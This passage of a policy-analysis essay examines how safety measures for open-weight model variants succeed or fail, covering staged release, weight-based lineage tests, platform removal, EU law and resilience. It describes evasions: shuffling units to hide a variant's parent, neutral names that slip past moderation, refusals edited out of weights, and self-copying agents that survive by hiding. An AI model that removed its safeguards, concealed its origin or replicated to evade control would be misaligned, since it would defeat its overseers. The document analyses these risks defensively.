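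eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which co-wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, said that to his knowledge this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which can keep requiring organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

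A delay gives defenders a head start, but two weeks is short. Suppose that software maintainers repair half of the remaining flaws on such a list every 30 days. By the time the weights come out, they will have repaired

1 − 0.5^(14/30) = 0.28

or 28%, leaving about 1,760 of the 2,436 flaws open. A delay of 60 days would give them time to repair 75%. The real repair rate may be quite different, but a developer could estimate it and choose the delay accordingly.

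Staging also gives the developer a last chance to cancel the release. This is a safeguard only if some test result would lead the developer to cancel. M's developer could name that result in advance. Once the weights are released, the earlier restrictions quickly lose their effect, as the modified versions of GLM-5.3 showed.

Some technical schemes would let a developer stay longer at an intermediate stage. In split deployment, users run most of the model themselves while a few layers remain on the developer's server. This is slow because the two parts must exchange data for every fragment of text, and attackers can often reconstruct the missing layers if they are a small part of the model. Other schemes tie a model to approved hardware or encrypt its weights. According to Casper and colleagues, current systems for computing with encrypted weights can handle only tens of millions of them,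 and M has 30 billion.

### Recovering an undeclared parent

After release, the assessor needs to know which models descend from M. Makers don't have to tag a model's parent, and they could lie in the compulsory lineage records that Rana and Singh propose, but evidence of descent in the weights is harder to fake.

M's developer could add a watermark before release, such as an unusual answer to a secret prompt or a faint pattern of noise across the weights. Quantization, fine-tuning and merging can make some watermarks undetectable. More durable ones exist, but distillation or a combination of changes can still defeat them.

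Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a method that needs no watermark. It makes use of the fact that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Someone can swap two units, along with their connections, and the model will give the same answers. Two models trained from different random starting points therefore have unrelated orders, while a fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order. In simplified form, a test of whether a suspect model is related to M has four steps:

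1. Take the same layer from M and from the suspect.
2. Compare each unit in M with the unit in the same position in the suspect, and average the similarities.
3. Shuffle the suspect's units at random and repeat the comparison, say 999 times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the original order) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If no shuffle matches the original order, p is 1/1,000, meaning that an unrelated model would produce such a result only about once in a thousand tests. Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including those where one model had undergone long fine-tuning.

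A developer who wants to hide a variant's origin can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the variant's units before uploading it. The researchers therefore developed a second version that first matches units by their activity. It still works after shuffling and some design changes, but it doesn't give exact probabilities.

A positive result shows that two models are related, but not which came first. Other researchers have reconstructed whole family trees from weights alone, but Casper and colleagues list several gaps in such methods. The methods mostly assume a single parent, so they work poorly on merged models. They also work poorly on distilled models and can't reliably measure how much each of several parents contributed.

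Comparing all 3,192,960 models on Hugging Face with one another would take about 5.1 trillion tests, but comparing each of them with M takes only one test per model, and the assessor can skip models of the wrong size. False alarms are still a problem. A threshold of one in a thousand would flag about 20 of 20,000 unrelated models by chance, so the assessor should repeat the tests on flagged models with many more shuffles before accusing anyone.

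To find uncensored variants that aren't advertised as such, Lin and colleagues mapped how models were connected through fine-tuning, merging, compression and shared datasets, including datasets with harmful content. They labelled a small number of examples and trained a program to recognise others from their connections. The resulting list included an ordinary base model, so being listed is a reason to test a model but doesn't prove that someone removed its refusals.

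### Reporting incidents and watching public copies

Lineage information is most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose a customer complains that the invoice agent threatened them. If the firm reports which model file and template it used, the assessor can look for other firms with the same files. A file is easiest to identify by its hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters them.

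Public incident records rarely give enough detail to trace a model's lineage. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the harm and names the platform. That helps regulators decide where to look, but an assessor would also need to know which files people had used.

Many incidents will never reach a database, because a firm may not know which model is inside a product it bought, and a criminal won't report anything. Researchers who look for faults in good faith can also face legal action, since some large open-weight developers don't consistently protect them from it. M's developer could promise such protection and publish an address for reports.

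Tse and colleagues suggest two further sources of information. Testers can regularly check the variants on public hosts, and providers of closed models can share the patterns of abuse they see on their own servers, since criminals probably misuse open-weight models in similar ways. Neither source would show what happens on a private machine.

### Hosting platforms and uneven removal

Hugging Face, where most people look for models, can remove harmful variants. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, the platform removed a variant of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, as Stokel-Walker reported in November.

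The same uploader still had several similar models on Hugging Face, including another GLM-5.3 variant that didn't refuse requests, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Other accounts offered models for cyberattacks. One model's makers said they had tested whether it could produce working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others.

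Moderating variants is difficult partly because of how Hugging Face's policy is worded. In May 2026 it covered content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026). Almost any good programming model can generate such code if asked, so moderators have to judge what a variant is for, and an uploader can make that harder by choosing a neutral name. Testing each variant would be more reliable, but the site receives far too many uploads to test them all thoroughly.

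Enforcement is patchy even where the policy is explicit. Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without the subject's consent. Yet AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when plainly asked, and that only 3% of the tools had any moderation, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found tools made to produce such images of senior American politicians, also in breach of the policy.

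Removing models can prompt people to make more copies. Under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai banned some models and gave uploaders a short time before deleting them. Users organised on the chat service Discord to move the banned models to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. The episode shows that payment companies can influence what a platform hosts, and that a warning period helps archivists as well as honest makers who want to appeal.

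Short of deleting variants, platforms could display M's original licence and warnings on every known descendant, rank untested variants lower in search results, or check the identity of people who download the riskiest files.

### Controlling replication and rewards

In the abstract of *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues call for measures aimed at evolution itself that "gate replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and reshape selection pressures".

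Gating replication would require agents to get permission before starting new copies of themselves. Cloud companies could enforce this on the machines they rent out, but nobody could enforce it on a home computer.

Treating variants like genetic material would mean scrutinising adapters, merges and other parts that pass on traits, as well as whole models. A host could screen adapters before listing them, much as some companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. This would require tests that can identify dangerous adapters, and current tests would miss hidden triggers and many broad changes in behaviour.

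Reshaping selection pressures is the most practical proposal for M, because it doesn't require anyone to control every copy. In the earlier example with three groups, an uncensored variant slowly took over because its average copying rate was 1.12, against 1.07 for the safeguarded one. Suppose leaderboards began to publish safety results and businesses responded by copying the safeguarded variant at a rate of 1.2 instead of 1.1. Its average would then be

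0.7 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.14

and it would gain ground instead. Makers might also start training their models to do well on the published tests without becoming safer in general, so leaderboard operators would have to keep some questions private and change them often.

Rana and Singh add that agents should be signed and revocable. A maker would attach a digital signature to an agent, and a public list would show which signatures have been revoked. An email provider or bank could check the list and refuse revoked agents. This wouldn't stop the agent from running, but the invoice agent can do little harm if no email provider will send its messages. The scheme works only if important services check signatures and refuse unsigned agents, which would also shut out many harmless hobby projects.

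#### Whether partial control favours evasion

Nobody can control all of M's reproduction. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, warns that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, so an assessor needs to know whether partial control is better than none.

Suppose two uncensored variants of M are equally common. One advertises that it is uncensored, which makes it easy for both users and a platform's moderators to find. The other has a neutral name.

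| Variant | Monthly growth without removals | Copies removed each month | Monthly growth with removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly labelled | × 1.12 | 10% | × 1.008 |
| Neutral name | × 1.08 | 1% | × 1.069 |

Without removals, the number of uncensored copies grows to 3.2 times its starting level in a year, and 39% of the copies have the neutral name. With removals, it grows to only 1.7 times its starting level, but 67% have the neutral name. The institute is right that removal favours evasion, but removal is still useful because it leaves the family with about half as many uncensored copies as it would otherwise have.

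Evasion makes the assessor's record less reliable. Someone who searched only for openly labelled variants would see hardly any growth, even though the total had risen by two-thirds. Platforms that remove models by name should therefore also test a random sample of the rest.

In this example, the trait that evades detection is a file name a person chose, and it doesn't make the model harder to control. The warning is much more serious for agents that copy themselves. If defenders catch the conspicuous ones, the survivors may be those that hide best, and their copies would inherit whatever helped them hide. Restricting replication therefore makes most sense before such agents are common.

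### What the law requires

European Union law places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, and anyone who significantly changes such a model becomes a provider too. The European Commission judges case by case whether a change is significant, but generally presumes it is if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

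Suppose that M trained on 15 trillion fragments of text. By the usual rule of six operations per weight for each fragment, this took

6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 9 × 10²³ operations, so a fine-tuner would have to train M on another 5 trillion fragments to reach it. Fine-tuning on 100 million fragments takes about one fifty-thousandth as much compute.

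A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, that threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. M would be in the second group, so its threshold would be equivalent to about 185 billion fragments, still far more than most makers use.

The European Commission intended this outcome. The *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which spares a hospital or hobbyist from rules meant for large companies. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because someone can edit M's refusals out of its weights with hardly any training. Probably none of the 400 variants' makers would count as a provider under the one-third test.

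Models released under free and open-source licences are also exempt from some duties. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the licence must let people use, change and share the model without commercial restrictions. A developer loses the exemption by charging for commercial use, or by collecting users' personal data in exchange for access unless the purpose is strictly security. Models with systemic risk don't qualify, so the most capable open-weight models remain under the full rules.

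The EU's Digital Omnibus revised the implementation of the AI Act in 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes delays to some requirements, simpler duties for smaller organisations and wider restrictions on sexual deepfakes. The revision does not appear to have changed the one-third guideline.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers matter much less to an anonymous uploader with no turnover than to a company that sells services in Europe, and closing the European market to M wouldn't delete the copies people already have.

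#### The United States and China

The US government's actions in 2026 show the same limit. If M's developer received an order like the one that withdrew Fable 5 in June, it could only take down the official download. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 gave American companies useful information about the models, but a test result doesn't stop anyone from using them.

Laws against harmful uses don't always cover the tools used for them. Sharing sexual images of people without their consent is illegal in the United States and Britain. When Transformer reported on Hugging Face in June, neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools that make such images, though Britain had passed one and not yet implemented it.

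TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, addresses open models in its AI Safety Governance Framework, last updated in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. The framework is guidance, and information about risks, responsibilities and prohibited uses often gets lost when makers of variants shorten model cards and change licences.

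### Resilience for models that are already public

All the measures so far depend on influencing somebody who makes, hosts or chooses a variant. Resilience means preparing the rest of society to withstand harm from variants that nobody stopped. In 2026 the *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio and colleagues, added resilience as a fourth main area of safety research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

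Some defences work without identifying which model variant an attacker used. Against hacking, they include tools that help defenders more than attackers, and faster repair of important software. Against biological weapons, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders worldwide, so that someone with a dangerous recipe still can't get the materials.

Finding software flaws faster doesn't help much if people can't fix them faster. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that new AI models have increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. If a project used to receive 10 reports a month and now receives 110, but its maintainers can handle only 40, the backlog grows by 70 a month, and attackers with an open-weight model can search for the same flaws. Funding maintainers might therefore do more good than funding another tool for finding flaws.

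Quicker detection and better-protected machines would also slow a self-copying agent. If they halved both the number of times each copy tries to replicate and the share of attempts that succeed, each copy would produce a quarter as many new copies on average.

Limiting the harm from careless variants looks more like ordinary regulation. Limits on how often creditors may contact people would apply to the invoice agent whatever model it ran on. A complaints office could notice that 5,000 firms had begun to send similar threats, and email companies could slow down accounts that suddenly send hundreds of demands.

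The harm often falls on those who had no say in the release, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers. Open weights can also strengthen their defences. According to Tse and colleagues, the net effect depends on whether such defences spread faster than the models improve and reach attackers.

### Which selector each measure can influence

| Measure | Selector it influences | What it can change | Main way it fails |
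|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Base developer | What all descendants know at the start | Someone supplies the information later |
| Tamper-resistant training | Fine-tuner | How easily harmless training damages refusals | Attackers remove the safeguard cheaply |
| Staged release | Base developer | Whether and when the weights come out | The delay is too short for defenders to prepare |
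| Lineage records and tests | Application builder | Whether a builder knows a variant's parents and their flaws | Merging, distillation or deliberate concealment |
| Incident reports | Inference provider and application builder | How soon they drop a faulty variant | Nobody knows which files caused the harm |
| Removal and lower ranking | Hosting platform and, through it, converters and users | What people find first | Uploaders change names or move elsewhere |
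| Published safety results | Leaderboard operator and, through it, businesses | Which traits bring a variant popularity | Makers train for the test |
| Identity checks and signed agents | Inference provider | Which agents can rent machines or use important services | Copies run on private machines |
| EU duties on providers | Base developer and a few large modifiers | Testing, documentation and reporting | Small modifications can be dangerous |
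| Resilience | None directly | How much harm a bad variant does | Defences improve too slowly |
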